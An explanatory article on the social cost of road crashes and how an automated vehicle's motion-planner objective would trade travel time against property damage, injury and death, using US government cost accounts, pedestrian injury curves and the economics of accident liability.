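# Counting the full social cost of accidents in the objectives of automated vehicles

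## What does a road crash cost, and how much of it is property damage?

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which software does some or all of the driving. Many times each minute, a part of that software called the motion planner works out possible paths and speeds, compares them and picks one. To compare them it needs a rule that turns each possible action, or the outcome it predicts for that action, into a score. That rule is the vehicle's objective. Engineers also call it a cost function, a reward function or a utility function, partly depending on whether the planner looks for the lowest score or the highest. A simple objective adds up items such as travel time, hard braking and the chance of a collision, and multiplies each by a weight, the number that sets how much the item counts against the others:

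score of an action = (weight 1 × item 1) + (weight 2 × item 2) + …

Leaving an item out of this sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Suppose a planner can take either of two paths past a parked van. One adds $5 in expected vehicle damage, and the other passes closer to a cyclist and raises the chance of breaking the cyclist's leg. If the objective counts vehicle damage but not injury, the planner takes the path near the cyclist. The objective still gives the cyclist some protection because a collision would also dent the car, but only as much as the cost of the dent justifies.

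How much that omission matters depends on how much of the harm in a crash is property damage. US government statisticians have measured this in some detail.

### One crash, four measures

Suppose an empty automated taxi runs into the back of a car at a junction and moderately injures the driver, who is alone. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) calculated average costs for injuries of each severity in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Their averages for one moderate injury, in 2019 dollars, can serve as estimates of this crash's costs.

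The property loss is the damage to vehicles, cargo, buildings and roadside objects, here $9,616.

The economic cost, which covers monetary losses and lost output, totals $71,419. Besides the property loss, it includes $13,269 of medical care, $23,096 of lost paid work, $8,990 of lost unpaid work at home (such as cooking and child care), $8,220 of insurance administration and $6,243 of legal costs. It also includes $1,339 for the traffic jam behind the crash and a few hundred dollars for emergency services and disruption at the driver's workplace.

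The full social cost also includes the pain and disability the injury causes the driver, valued at $402,341 in the same accounts. This brings the total cost of the crash to $473,760, of which property damage is 2%. US statisticians call this total the comprehensive cost, or societal harm.

The external cost is the part of the same $473,760 that does not fall on the person or firm whose choice caused the crash. Here that is the taxi company, which decided how its taxi drives. The company pays for its own bumper and perhaps, through its insurer, for the other car and the hospital bill. The external cost includes the time other motorists lose in the queue and any pain or lost income for which the injured driver is never compensated.

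### The US accounts for 2019

In 2019 road crashes in the United States killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles. About 60% of crashes that damage only property and about 32% of those that injure someone go unreported to police, so Blincoe and colleagues estimated the unreported crashes and included them.

They put the economic cost at $339.8 billion, or 1.6% of US gross domestic product. Property loss was the largest single item at $115.3 billion. Lost work, paid and unpaid, came to $106.3 billion, congestion to $36.0 billion and medical care to $30.9 billion. Insurance administration, legal costs, workplace disruption and emergency services made up the other $51.4 billion. Lost quality of life added $1,025.6 billion, three times all of those items together, and raised the full social cost to $1,365.4 billion. The share of property therefore depends heavily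 on the total one divides by:

- $115.3 billion ÷ $339.8 billion = 34% of the economic cost
- $115.3 billion ÷ $1,365.4 billion = 8% of the full social cost

Property damage makes up less than 8% of the cost of crashes that injure people, because more than half of all property loss occurs in crashes that injure nobody. The table shows the average costs that Blincoe and colleagues calculated for each level of severity. The levels come from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors rate injuries by their threat to life. A person with several injuries gets the rating of the worst one. Costs are per person, except in the top row, where they are per vehicle.

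| Outcome | Number in 2019 | Property loss | Economic cost | Full social cost | Property as share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged vehicle, nobody hurt | 19,288,139 | $3,200 | $5,251 | $5,251 | 61% |
| Unhurt person in an injury crash | 4,525,901 | $1,864 | $3,252 | $3,252 | 57% |
| Minor injury | 3,875,265 | $9,650 | $19,344 | $60,456 | 16% |
| Moderate injury | 427,119 | $9,616 | $71,419 | $473,760 | 2% |
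| Serious injury | 141,167 | $17,835 | $280,726 | $2,044,607 | 0.9% |
| Severe injury | 19,285 | $20,565 | $675,727 | $3,613,735 | 0.6% |
| Critical injury | 7,187 | $23,234 | $979,328 | $6,048,251 | 0.4% |
| Death | 36,500 | $15,185 | $1,606,644 | $11,258,495 | 0.1% |

The full cost rises more than two-thousandfold from the top row to the bottom. Property loss peaks at about seven times its top-row value, and it is lower for a death than for a serious injury. On these averages, a repair bill is a very poor guide to how badly a crash hurt people.

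The economic cost is a better guide to the harm but still leaves out most of it. By this measure, a death costs $1.6 million, over 90% of which is lost work and legal costs, compared with $11.3 million in the full account. Medical care is a very small part of either figure, averaging $17,289 for someone who dies, compared with $363,229 for someone who survives a critical injury.

Deaths account for 30% of the full social cost and nonfatal injuries for 61%, so an objective that included deaths and property damage but not nonfatal injuries would miss more than half of the total. Minor injuries alone, at about $60,000 each, add up to $234 billion, twice the national property loss. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists make up 5% of the economic cost and 9% of the full cost.

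### Where the price of a death comes from

Most of the $11.3 million is based on what economists call the value of a statistical life (VSL). The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), defines it as the extra cost that people would willingly bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. The VSL therefore puts a price on small reductions in risk spread over many people, rather than on a particular person's life. The department concedes that the name causes misunderstanding, and many people object to putting any price on life.

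Imagine 10,000 drivers who use the same road. A new barrier would cut each driver's chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, and each of them would pay up to $1,000 for it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die:

VSL = payment per person ÷ cut in risk per person = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

The department assumes that willingness to pay grows in proportion to the risk, so the same driver would pay $2,000 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000. The assumption fails once the payment takes up a substantial part of a person's income, so a VSL is valid only for small risks. This limit matters little for a motion planner, because nearly all its choices in ordinary traffic involve small probabilities.

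Nobody sells safety by itself, so economists have to infer its price from other transactions. In the 1960s and 1970s they instead valued a life at the victim's expected earnings. This method is widely thought to give too low a figure, because people don't value their family and friends mainly for what they earn. The most widely cited evidence now comes from wages. Economists compare jobs with different death rates, adjust for other differences between the jobs and the workers, and estimate how much more employers must pay for the extra danger.

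For its 2013 revision, the department found 15 wage studies that used a complete US count of deaths at work. It kept nine, whose estimates ran from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, and took their average, $9.1 million. The six it dropped included two whose estimates it considered implausibly high, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million. Including those two would raise the average to about $12.7 million. The method assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, and it applies a figure inferred from workers to children and retired people.

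The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The department gets this figure by adjusting its 2013 base each year for prices and real incomes. At $14.2 million, cutting one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $142. The same value applies to everyone in the country, whatever their age, income or way of travelling, so a pedestrian's death counts as much as the death of a passenger in an expensive car.

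Blincoe and colleagues started with the 2019 value, $10.9 million, and subtracted about $1.25 million for after-tax wages and household work. People who pay to stay alive are paying partly to keep earning and looking after a household, and the economic cost of a death already includes both. The remaining $9.65 million is the entry for lost quality of life. Adding the $1.61 million economic cost gives the $11.26 million in the table.

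### Injuries as fractions of a life

Few studies of what people would pay to avoid an injury distinguish a sprain from a spinal injury, so analysts value injuries as fractions of a death. They measure the loss in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), on a scale where a year in perfect health counts as 1 and death as 0. Someone who spends ten years in a condition rated at 0.8 loses two QALYs.

Blincoe and colleagues started the ratings with physicians' judgments of how much, and for how long, each type of injury affects thinking, movement, lifting and bending, the senses, pain and appearance. Because those judgments are now about 40 years old, the researchers rescaled the judgments for patients admitted to hospital to match newer studies, from five countries, of how injured people fared. In a few cases the calculated loss was greater than the loss from death, so they capped it at the person's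 full life expectancy.

They valued a minor injury at 0.43% of the loss in a death, a moderate one at 4.2%, a serious one at 18.3%, a severe one at 30.4% and a critical one at 52.5%. A serious injury thus costs about $1.76 million in lost quality of life (18.3% of $9.65 million), excluding medical bills.

Another federal scale, in the Department of Transportation's guidance, sets the five injury levels at 0.3%, 4.7%, 10.5%, 26.6% and 59.3% of the VSL. FMCSA, the agency that regulates trucks and buses, still used those fractions in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). The two scales agree fairly well at most levels, but a serious injury is 10.5% of the VSL on this scale and 18.3% on the other, so an engineer taking an objective's weights from official figures would have to choose between them.

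### How firm the totals are

The price of a death is by far the least certain input. Published VSL estimates run from a few million dollars to more than $30 million. Following the department's advice, Blincoe and colleagues recalculated the national total with a VSL 40% lower and 40% higher, and got $869 billion and $1.76 trillion. Both figures are probably about 3% too low, because the totals in their appendix correspond to about 33,000 deaths instead of 36,500. Property damage makes up 13% of the total at the low VSL and 6% at the high one. It would be the main cost of road crashes only if lost quality of life were left out almost entirely.

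British officials count in a similar way. Transport Scotland, the Scottish government's transport agency, takes its cost for each casualty from the valuation for Great Britain. This includes lost output, medical treatment and a human cost that goes beyond the consumption of goods and services. The agency then adds vehicle and property damage, police time and insurance administration for each collision. Although the casualty values are the same, the average cost of a collision differs between Scotland and Great Britain because the number of casualties per collision and the proportion of fatal and serious ones differ. In the US accounts, too, the cost of a crash depends mostly on how many people it hurts and how badly.

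Nobody has repeated the full federal exercise for a later year. IIHS, in *Fatality Facts 2024*, still gives $340 billion as the Department of Transportation's most recent estimate of annual economic cost (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund). Two groups have scaled the federal figures forward:

- Miller and McKnight (2026), in *Costs of Motor Vehicle Crashes to Employers*, put the economic cost of crashes in 2023 at $350 billion in 2024 dollars, without congestion. The 2019 total without congestion was about $304 billion in 2019 dollars.
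- TRIP, a transportation research group, estimated that fatal and serious crashes in 2022 did $1.9 trillion of societal harm, as ATSSA (2023), in *TRIP releases updated state by state safety statistics*, reported. Of this, $465 billion was economic cost and $1.4 trillion lost quality of life.

The two economic totals differ by too much for a one-year gap to explain, so neither deserves much weight as a measure of the trend. Deaths are back near their 2019 level. In *The Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes*, the U.S. Department of Transportation estimates 36,640 for 2025. The value the department assigns to preventing a death has risen by 30% since 2019, mostly because prices and incomes rose.

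According to FMCSA, a large-truck crash costs $49,398 without injury, $326,810 with injuries and $15.2 million if it is fatal, in 2023 dollars. A fatal crash therefore costs about 308 times as much as one without injury.

### Who pays

Blincoe and colleagues also traced who paid the $340 billion. Private insurers covered 54% of it, the people in the crashes 23%, and governments 9%, or about $230 in taxes per household. The other 14% fell on third parties such as delayed motorists, employers, charities and hospitals left with unpaid bills. Since insurers get their money from policyholders, most of whom did not crash that year, the researchers conclude that people outside the crashes bear roughly three-quarters of the economic cost.

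Who bears the cost varies considerably by item. Insurers pay 72% of property loss and vehicle owners pay the rest. Congestion costs fall entirely on other people. Injured people and their families bear 67% of the cost of lost household work and 31% of the cost of lost paid work. Employers pay a larger share than the federal categories suggest, because much of their spending goes through insurance. Miller and McKnight estimate that employers paid 17% of the economic cost in 2023. Injuries to workers and their families outside working hours accounted for 43% of employers' spending.

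All of these shares leave out lost quality of life, valued at $1,026 billion. If that loss is assigned to the people who suffered it, before any compensation for pain and suffering, crash victims' share of the cost rises from 23% to about 81%. The statement that society pays three-quarters of the cost of crashes is therefore true only of the economic cost.

These categories separate the people in a crash from everyone else, so they do not measure external cost either. External cost falls on anyone other than whoever made the choice, including the person in the other car. If an automated taxi hits a cyclist, the federal accounts place the cyclist among the crash victims. For the company that runs the taxi, the cyclist's injury is an external cost, except to the extent that a court or an insurance contract makes the company pay for it.

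## How would a car drive differently if it counted only property?

The two examples below put the crash costs above into a car's objective to show how it would drive. They use official figures where they exist and mark the rest as assumptions.

### A scraped car or a risk to a pedestrian

Suppose an automated car is driving down a narrow street when a pedestrian ahead wanders towards the kerb. The planner can steer away and scrape a parked vehicle, which will certainly do $20,000 of damage but hurt nobody. Or it can stay on its path, with some probability *p* of killing the pedestrian. Assume that nothing else can happen. An objective that looks for the lowest expected cost favours the scrape when

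$20,000 < p × cost of the death

so the chance of death at which the car should change its mind is $20,000 divided by whatever the objective counts as the cost of a death.

| What the objective counts | Cost of the death | The scrape is better if the chance of death exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Property loss | $3,200 (assumed) | never |
| Economic cost | $1,606,644 | 1.2% |
| Full social cost | $11,258,495 | 0.18% |
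| Current VSL alone | $14,200,000 | 0.14% |

The assumed $3,200 is the average damage to a vehicle in a crash that hurts nobody, and hitting a pedestrian probably damages a car no more than that. If the car counts only property, it stays on its path even if it is certain to kill the pedestrian, because $3,200 is less than the $20,000 in damage from scraping the parked vehicle. If it also counts the risk of death at the current VSL, it scrapes the parked vehicle once the chance of death passes about 1 in 710. The true threshold is lower, because pedestrians who survive being hit are usually injured.

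### Choosing a speed past parked cars

Choices between two collisions are rare. Planners choose a speed all the time, though, and usually before anything has gone wrong. Take a street with parked cars along one side, from between which someone may step out. For each speed, the objective has to add up

total cost of a pass = time cost + (probability of a crash × cost of the crash)

Driving faster lowers the first term and raises the second.

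The price of time comes from *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a U.S. Department of Transportation presentation for applicants for federal road and freight grants. It values travel time at $21.80 per person per hour and assumes an average of 1.52 people per vehicle. One vehicle's time is therefore worth $33.14 an hour, or a little under one cent a second.

For the car's reactions, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, provide reasonable values. They studied this same situation and assumed that the car takes 1 second to respond and then slows by 6.5 metres per second every second, which most cars can manage on an ordinary road. The remaining inputs are assumptions made for this example:

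- The row of parked cars is 100 metres long and the speed limit is 50 km/h.
- On one pass in ten million, an adult steps out 15 metres in front of the car and stays in its path.
- Hitting that person does $3,200 of property damage.

If the car is travelling at speed *v* when the person appears at distance *D*, it covers *v* × 1 second before the brakes act. It then hits the person at speed *u*, where

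u² = v² − 2 × 6.5 × (D − v × 1 second)

with speeds in metres per second. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time. For a person 15 metres away, the highest speed from which it can stop is 32 km/h. At 40 km/h it hits the person at 31 km/h, and at 50 km/h it hits them at 48 km/h, because it uses up nearly all of the 15 metres before it starts to brake.

What happens to the person depends mainly on that impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated the relationship from 202 US crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. Investigators had worked out each impact speed from evidence such as the vehicle's data recorder or how far the pedestrian was thrown. Severe crashes were over-represented in the sample, so Monfort and Mueller reweighted it to match the national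 mix of injuries. They put the risk of death at 10% for an impact at 50 km/h, 25% at 59, 50% at 68, 75% at 77 and 90% at 86. An S-shaped curve fits all five points:

risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.124 × (impact speed in km/h − 68)))

Increasing speed by about a third, from 50 to 68 km/h, makes death five times as likely. The risk of a serious or worse injury, including death, is already 10% at 24 km/h and reaches 50% at 49 km/h. The risk of a moderate or worse injury reaches 50% at 35 km/h.

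The chance of each outcome comes from curves of the same shape for the two injury thresholds (with slopes of 0.088 and 0.083), and the cost of each outcome is its average in the 2019 accounts. The table shows the result in cents per pass. The total is slightly too low because it uses the cost of a serious injury for all survivors whose injuries are serious or worse.

| Driving speed | Impact speed | Risk of death if someone steps out | Time cost | Total, property only | Total, economic cost | Total, full social cost |
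|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | none | 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 32 km/h | none | 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | **10.4** |
| 35 km/h | 18 km/h | 0.2% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| 40 km/h | 31 km/h | 1.0% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| 45 km/h | 40 km/h | 3.0% | 7.4 | 7.4 | **8.9** | 18.2 |
| 50 km/h | 48 km/h | 7.8% | 6.6 | **6.7** | 9.3 | 25.1 |

If the objective counts only property, the best speed is the speed limit, and it would be higher without one. The expected damage to the car is 0.03 cents per pass, too little to justify braking. Counting the economic cost lowers the best speed to about 45 km/h, and counting the full social cost lowers it to 32 km/h, the highest speed at which the car can still stop.

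These speeds depend on how often people step out, and the figure of one in ten million passes is a guess. If it happened once in a million passes, 32 km/h would also be the best speed under the economic cost. If it happened once in a hundred million, the best speed would be about 47 km/h even under the full social cost. The gap between the objectives depends less on the guess. Slowing to 32 km/h is worthwhile under the full social cost if someone steps out on more than about one pass in 27 million, but if only property counts, the rate has to be above one in 86,000, which is about 300 times as high.

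The crash costs are in 2019 dollars and the value of time is in 2024 dollars, so the table somewhat understates the cost of crashes relative to delay. Correcting this would either lower the best speeds or leave them unchanged. More seriously, the injury curve excludes children, who are the most likely to run out from between parked cars.

### Why a larger weight on property would not fix it

Giving property a larger weight might serve as a rough stand-in for the costs that a property-only objective leaves out. This would work to some extent in the speed example, because a large enough weight on damage to the bonnet would slow the car down.

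Scaling up the weight on property doesn't change the outcome in the first example. Multiplying both sides by 100 makes the scrape cost $2 million and the pedestrian's death $320,000, so the car still stays on its path. Scaling works only if property loss rises and falls with the harm to people, and for people outside vehicles it doesn't. Someone on foot carries perhaps a phone and a coat, and hitting them damages the car less than hitting a parked vehicle would. An objective that counts only property therefore ranks the two collisions in the wrong order, and changing the size of its one weight can't correct that.

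The same thing happens outside emergencies, as in the earlier choice between a parked van and a cyclist. A planner that minimises expected property loss would drive closer to the cyclist if the van were replaced with a $150,000 sports car, and farther from the cyclist if it were replaced with an old hatchback, even though the cyclist is equally fragile in each case.

Motorcycles are a less extreme case. Blincoe and colleagues put the economic cost of a damage-only crash at $3,183 for a motorcycle and $5,251 for the average vehicle. But 30% of police-reported injuries to motorcyclists are moderate or worse, compared with 16% for everyone hurt in crashes. A car that counted only property would therefore keep further away from the average vehicle than from a motorcycle, even though the motorcyclist is more exposed.

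The shape of an automated vehicle also affects how badly it injures a pedestrian, but it hardly changes the repair bill. For an impact at 56 km/h, Monfort and Mueller estimate a 52% risk of serious or worse injury from a vehicle with a bonnet as high as the median car's in their sample, and 91% from one as high as the median pickup's. At 24 km/h the risks are nearly equal, at 9% and 11%. The estimated risk of death was also higher for tall vehicles, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference. An objective that counts injuries would therefore make a tall vehicle slow down more than a low one near pedestrians, while an objective that counts only property damage would give it no reason to.

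### Would a car that counted all the harm ever move?

Engineers have a serious objection to weighting harm heavily. Almost every metre of city driving carries some chance of killing somebody, so if a death counts for $11 million or more, a planner's best option may be to creep along or stop.

Graubohm and colleagues show how easily this can happen. They gave a simulated vehicle a rule that it must always be able to stop for a person who might be hidden behind a parked vehicle. The highest speed the rule allows, for a hidden person at distance *D* along the road, is

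v = √(t²a² + 2aD) − ta

where *t* is the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. It is the same formula that gave 32 km/h above. In the simulation, though, *D* shrinks as the vehicle approaches the hiding place, and the permitted speed shrinks with it. Oncoming traffic forced the vehicle to pass three large recreational vehicles in a 30 km/h street with a gap of only 32.5 centimetres. Assuming that a hidden person would emerge at 1.6 metres per second, a walking pace, the vehicle slowed almost to a standstill at each one. The trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. With very pessimistic assumptions (slow reactions, black ice and pedestrians who sprint) it took 76.0 seconds.

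In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), an earlier controller got stuck after slowing the car to about 2 metres per second because a vehicle was blocking its view of a crossing. As the car slowed, the controller planned over a shorter stretch of road, until it could no longer find a way around the obstruction. The researchers judged the controller too conservative.

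However, the rule that Graubohm and colleagues tested assumes that a pedestrian is hidden behind every parked vehicle, and it puts no price on delay. Lost time is also a cost to society, so an objective that counts the full social cost has to include it. The 12.3 seconds lost under the milder assumptions are worth about 11 cents to the people in one average vehicle. With the same injury curves and costs as before, the expected harm from hitting an adult at 30 km/h is about $555,000. If slowing down would always prevent that collision, the delay is worth it when someone steps out on more than about one trip in five million. For the 59 seconds lost under the pessimistic assumptions, the threshold is about one trip in a million.

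Delays to other vehicles count in the same way. If four other vehicles are waiting behind, the 12.3-second delay costs five times as much, and crawling is worthwhile only if someone steps out on more than about one trip in a million. A car that stops in a busy junction can delay dozens of vehicles, so stopping there should require a much stronger reason than stopping in an empty side street.

Excessive caution can also cause crashes elsewhere if passengers go back to driving themselves. The accounts by Blincoe and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this harm. Motorcycles covered 19.7 billion miles in 2019, or 0.6% of all US driving, which implies a total of about 3.3 trillion miles. Dividing the full social cost of $1,365 billion by that distance gives roughly 40 cents of crash harm per mile. If an automated taxi did half as much harm per mile as an average driver, each five-mile trip it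 lost by being too slow would add about $1 of expected harm, as much as delaying one vehicle by nearly two minutes. If the taxi is no safer than a human driver, the lost trip adds no expected crash harm.

Officials already add delay and deaths together, partly because rules that make travel safer sometimes slow it down, according to USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*. The department's grant presentation gives the example of a $50 million project to separate a road from a railway. The crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. USDOT values the delay at $403,155 a year and the deaths at $9.59 million a year. Over ten years, after discounting, the project's benefits are about $57 million and its costs $41 million. The time savings alone would be worth only about $2.3 million, so an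 analyst who left out the deaths would reject the project.

A planner can often also reduce the risk without losing much time. Graubohm and colleagues note that where the street is wide enough, leaving more room beside the parked vehicles can make most of the slowing unnecessary. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a planner that allowed for people hidden between parked cars detected a pedestrian 6.5 metres away, stopped briefly, let the pedestrian cross and drove on. This was a single staged encounter, so it shows only that a car can be this cautious without getting stuck.

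So the objection holds against a rule that ignores probability or delay, but it holds against full counting only if the planner's probabilities are wrong, which they may well be. Graubohm and colleagues say that measuring the remaining risk would require data on how often people step into the road from hidden places in the area where the vehicle operates. Such data are hard to collect. If someone steps out on one pass in ten million, a fleet has to make about ten million passes to expect a single case, and far more to tell a quiet street from one beside a school. A planner that applied one average figure to both would drive too slowly on the quiet street and too fast beside the school.

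In the parked-car example, when nobody is waiting behind, underestimating the danger tenfold costs about five times as much as overestimating it tenfold. Suppose people step out once in a hundred million passes, but the planner's estimate is once in ten million. The car drives at 32 km/h instead of 47 and wastes about 2 cents a pass. If the true and estimated rates are swapped, the car drives at 47 km/h when it should drive at 32, and the extra expected harm, less the value of the time saved, comes to about 10 cents a pass.

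## Why might owners and developers leave other people's losses out?

The calculations so far assume that somebody wants the car to count the full social cost. In practice, a company chooses the weights, and its customers decide whether to buy the car or ride in it. Both have reasons to avoid crashes, since the customer may get hurt and the company may get sued. But each will tend to count only the losses it expects to bear, which can be much smaller than the total. Economists began working out the size of this gap for human drivers in the 1960s, and most of their reasoning also applies to software.

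### Two cars and $50,000

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) illustrates the problem with a collision between two driverless cars. Their owners, A and B, each lose $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000.

Suppose A can buy a safer car for an extra $1,000. In Shavell's example the two cars come close enough to collide 50 times a year, and 0.3% of those encounters end in a crash. The safer car would cut that to 0.25%. (Real crash rates are far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The upgrade prevents 0.025 crashes a year, which is worth

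- 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250 to A and B together
- 0.025 × $25,000 = $625 to A alone

The safer car is worth its price to society, but A won't buy it. The same problem affects how much A travels. If A travels another 1,000 miles, expected crash losses rise by $750, but A bears only $375 of that. A will therefore make some trips that do more harm than they are worth.

Strict liability, the simplest way to make people pay for the harm they cause, can leave owners' costs unchanged when two cars collide. Under this rule, whoever causes a loss pays for it, whether or not they did anything wrong. In a two-car collision, each owner both causes a loss and suffers one. If each loss is $25,000, A and B owe each other $25,000. The payments cancel, so each owner still bears a $25,000 loss, as they would with no liability.

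Making the manufacturers pay under strict liability doesn't help either. A's manufacturer now compensates B, and B's manufacturer compensates A. To break even, A's manufacturer must recover this money from A, and Shavell shows that a fee per mile suits both of them best. At 10,000 miles a year the fee comes to $3,750 with the cheaper car and $3,125 with the safer one, so A again saves only $625. Strict liability doesn't increase the overall pressure on manufacturers to prevent crashes, because it replaces equal pressure from buyers who would otherwise bear their own losses.

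Shavell would keep the payment but send it to the state. A pays the state $25,000 for B's loss, gets nothing from B, and so also bears A's own $25,000 loss. The crash now costs A $50,000, so the safer car saves A $1,250 and A buys it. The result is the same if the manufacturers pay the state and recover the money through the fee per mile.

After such a crash, A and B together are $100,000 worse off, although it did only $50,000 of harm. Because they are strangers and choose their cars and mileage separately, each has to face the whole loss that a better decision would prevent. If they made those choices together, $100,000 would be too much.

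Courts more often ask who was at fault. Suppose a manufacturer has to compensate the other owner only if its car was less safe than it should have been. The cheaper car then comes with a mileage fee, and the fee and A's own losses total $7,500 a year. The safer car has no fee and costs A $4,125, including the extra $1,000, so A buys it. But because the manufacturer of a safe enough car pays nothing, A again counts half the loss when deciding how far to travel.

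| Who pays whom | What a crash costs A | Does A buy the safer car? | Share of crash losses A counts when choosing how far to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | $25,000 | No | Half |
| Owners pay each other | $25,000 | No | Half |
| Manufacturers pay the other car's owner | $25,000, through the fee | No | Half |
| Manufacturers pay their own customer, if the car was not safe enough | $25,000 | No | Half |
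| Manufacturers pay the other car's owner, if the car was not safe enough | $25,000 with the safer car | Yes | Half |
| Owners or manufacturers pay the state | $50,000 | Yes | All |

Choosing the weights in an objective is also a safety decision. When a planner keeps a longer gap, passengers give up time instead of $1,000. By Shavell's reasoning, a company that provided only as much caution as its customers would pay for would give a two-car crash half the weight it should, because customers would pay to avoid only their own losses.

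### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Shavell assumes that all vehicles are fully automated, that every crash involves exactly two of them, that manufacturers compete, and that buyers know how safe each car is. He also assumes that travellers are risk-neutral, meaning that a 10% chance of losing $10,000 is as bad to them as losing $1,000 for certain.

If A loses $25,000 and B loses $20,000 in an accident, strict liability makes each pay for the other's loss, so neither faces the full $45,000. Travellers who dislike risk can insure against it, and Shavell expects premiums to depend on mileage and the car's safety, which would preserve the incentive to drive less and choose safer cars.

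The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides are strictly liable, because the gap arises from A receiving compensation as well as paying it. If an automated car hits a human driver who did nothing wrong, and only the automated side is strictly liable, that side pays for the driver's loss and gets nothing for its own. It therefore bears the whole $50,000, even though the money goes to the victim. So while most cars still have human drivers, ordinary strict liability for the makers of automated ones would work better than the model implies.

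The case for Shavell's scheme weakens as one company's share of the traffic grows. Shavell leaves out rented vehicles, and a robotaxi company owns its fleet. If two of its taxis collide and it has to compensate everyone on board, it already bears the entire loss. Making it pay the state as well would make it too cautious, just as paying twice would make A and B too cautious if they decided together.

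Two practical objections remain. The first is that victims would get nothing from whoever hit them. Shavell replies that their own insurance can compensate them more cheaply than the courts do, which is a fair reply for insured car owners but a weak one for uninsured pedestrians. The second is that both parties would gain by hiding the crash, since together they would save an amount equal to all the damage. Shavell relies on electronic records and compulsory reporting to prevent this, and doubts that the scheme suits other kinds of accident where no such records exist.

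### The cost of one more car on the road

Long before driverless cars, Vickrey (1968), in *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance*, argued that each driver in a pure two-car accident should pay its entire cost, so that together they pay twice the cost. This would apply even if only one of them drove badly, because either could have prevented the accident by taking the train. Vickrey also separated two questions that courts answer together, so the amount charged to the people who create a danger need not match the amount given to the people it injures.

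Vickrey saw that the argument has limits. Some cars are so badly maintained or driven that they would have hit something else anyway, and heavy traffic makes some people drive more carefully. As a rough test, he compared California freeways in the early 1960s. Four-lane stretches with lighter traffic had 1.18 accidents per million vehicle miles, and busier ones had 1.45. The additional traffic on the busier stretches therefore added 1.98 accidents per million vehicle miles, well above either average.

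Comparing busy roads with quiet ones can mislead because they also differ in other ways. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, instead followed each US state from 1987 to 1995 and measured how insurance costs changed as its traffic grew denser. In California, where the average driver paid $744 a year in premiums according to their 2005 draft, one more typical driver raised other people's insurance costs by a total of $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the statistical model. In North Dakota, where roads are much emptier, the effect was about $10 and indistinguishable from zero.

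According to the draft, charging drivers for this external cost in every state would raise $220 billion a year, about twice what the country spent on car insurance. The figure can exceed total insured losses because it counts a crash once for each vehicle whose absence would have prevented it, in line with Vickrey's argument. It leaves out traffic delays and all uninsured losses, including much of the harm to injured people. If uninsured losses follow the same pattern as insured ones, the true external cost could be 3.5 times as high.

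The exact amounts are less certain than the pattern. *Erratum* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2007) corrects the original paper, and a later comparison with Japan, *Traffic congestion and accident externality*, gives the top of the Californian range as $2,432. Using the same method, the comparison found only $248 to $802 per driver in Kyoto, where traffic is about as dense, although the difference is smaller per mile. All these estimates concern how much people drive rather than how they drive, and all the drivers were human. They support Shavell's claim that much of the cost of a crash falls on others, but they don't show what an automated car's external cost would be.

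### When the victim is on foot

Without liability, self-interest is a poor safeguard in two-car crashes and almost none for pedestrians. In Shavell's collision, A stands to lose $25,000. Someone whose car kills a pedestrian may lose only the cost of a dent, which was about 0.03% of the full social cost in the earlier example.

Liability does far more good here, because the pedestrian pays nothing in return that would offset it. Shavell notes that when victims suffer all the harm, strict liability makes the injurer bear the whole loss, provided that careless victims lose their claim. That condition gives pedestrians a reason to look before they cross, and it may become more important with automated traffic. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser warn in *When Engineering Meets Economics* (2025) that people may adapt to automated vehicles day by day and even start behaving recklessly around them.

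Under present US law, a manufacturer is generally liable only if its product was defective. Making manufacturers strictly liable could greatly help people outside vehicles, although it achieves nothing in a collision between two driverless cars. Several American lawyers have proposed something close to this. One plan, in the Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents*, would replace negligence claims against drivers, no-fault insurance and product liability with a single liability regime for car makers.

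Whether a motion planner was defective is a hard technical question for a court. Shavell doubts that judges could say whether a car's sensors ought to detect black ice, or how much testing a new material needs. Deciding how many seconds of delay a cyclist's broken leg is worth would be at least as hard, and a court might never learn that the software contained a weight for that trade-off. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer these questions, because the company pays for the injury whatever caused it. The company can then look for the cheapest way to prevent the next one.

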